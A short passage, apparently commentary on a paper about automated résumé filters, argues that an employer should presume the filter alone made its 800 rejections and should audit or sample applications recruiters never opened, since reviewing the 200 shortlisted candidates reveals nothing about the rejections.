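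For an employer with a hard cut, the presumption of automation is more useful than advice about training or screen design. Assuming that the filter made all 800 rejections alone leads the employer to ask how it would check them. A better interface for reviewing the 200 shortlisted candidates wouldn't show whether the rejections were right.

The paper's practical approaches include auditing, sampling and feedback from affected people. An audit or sample helps rejected applicants only if it covers applications that the recruiters never opened.
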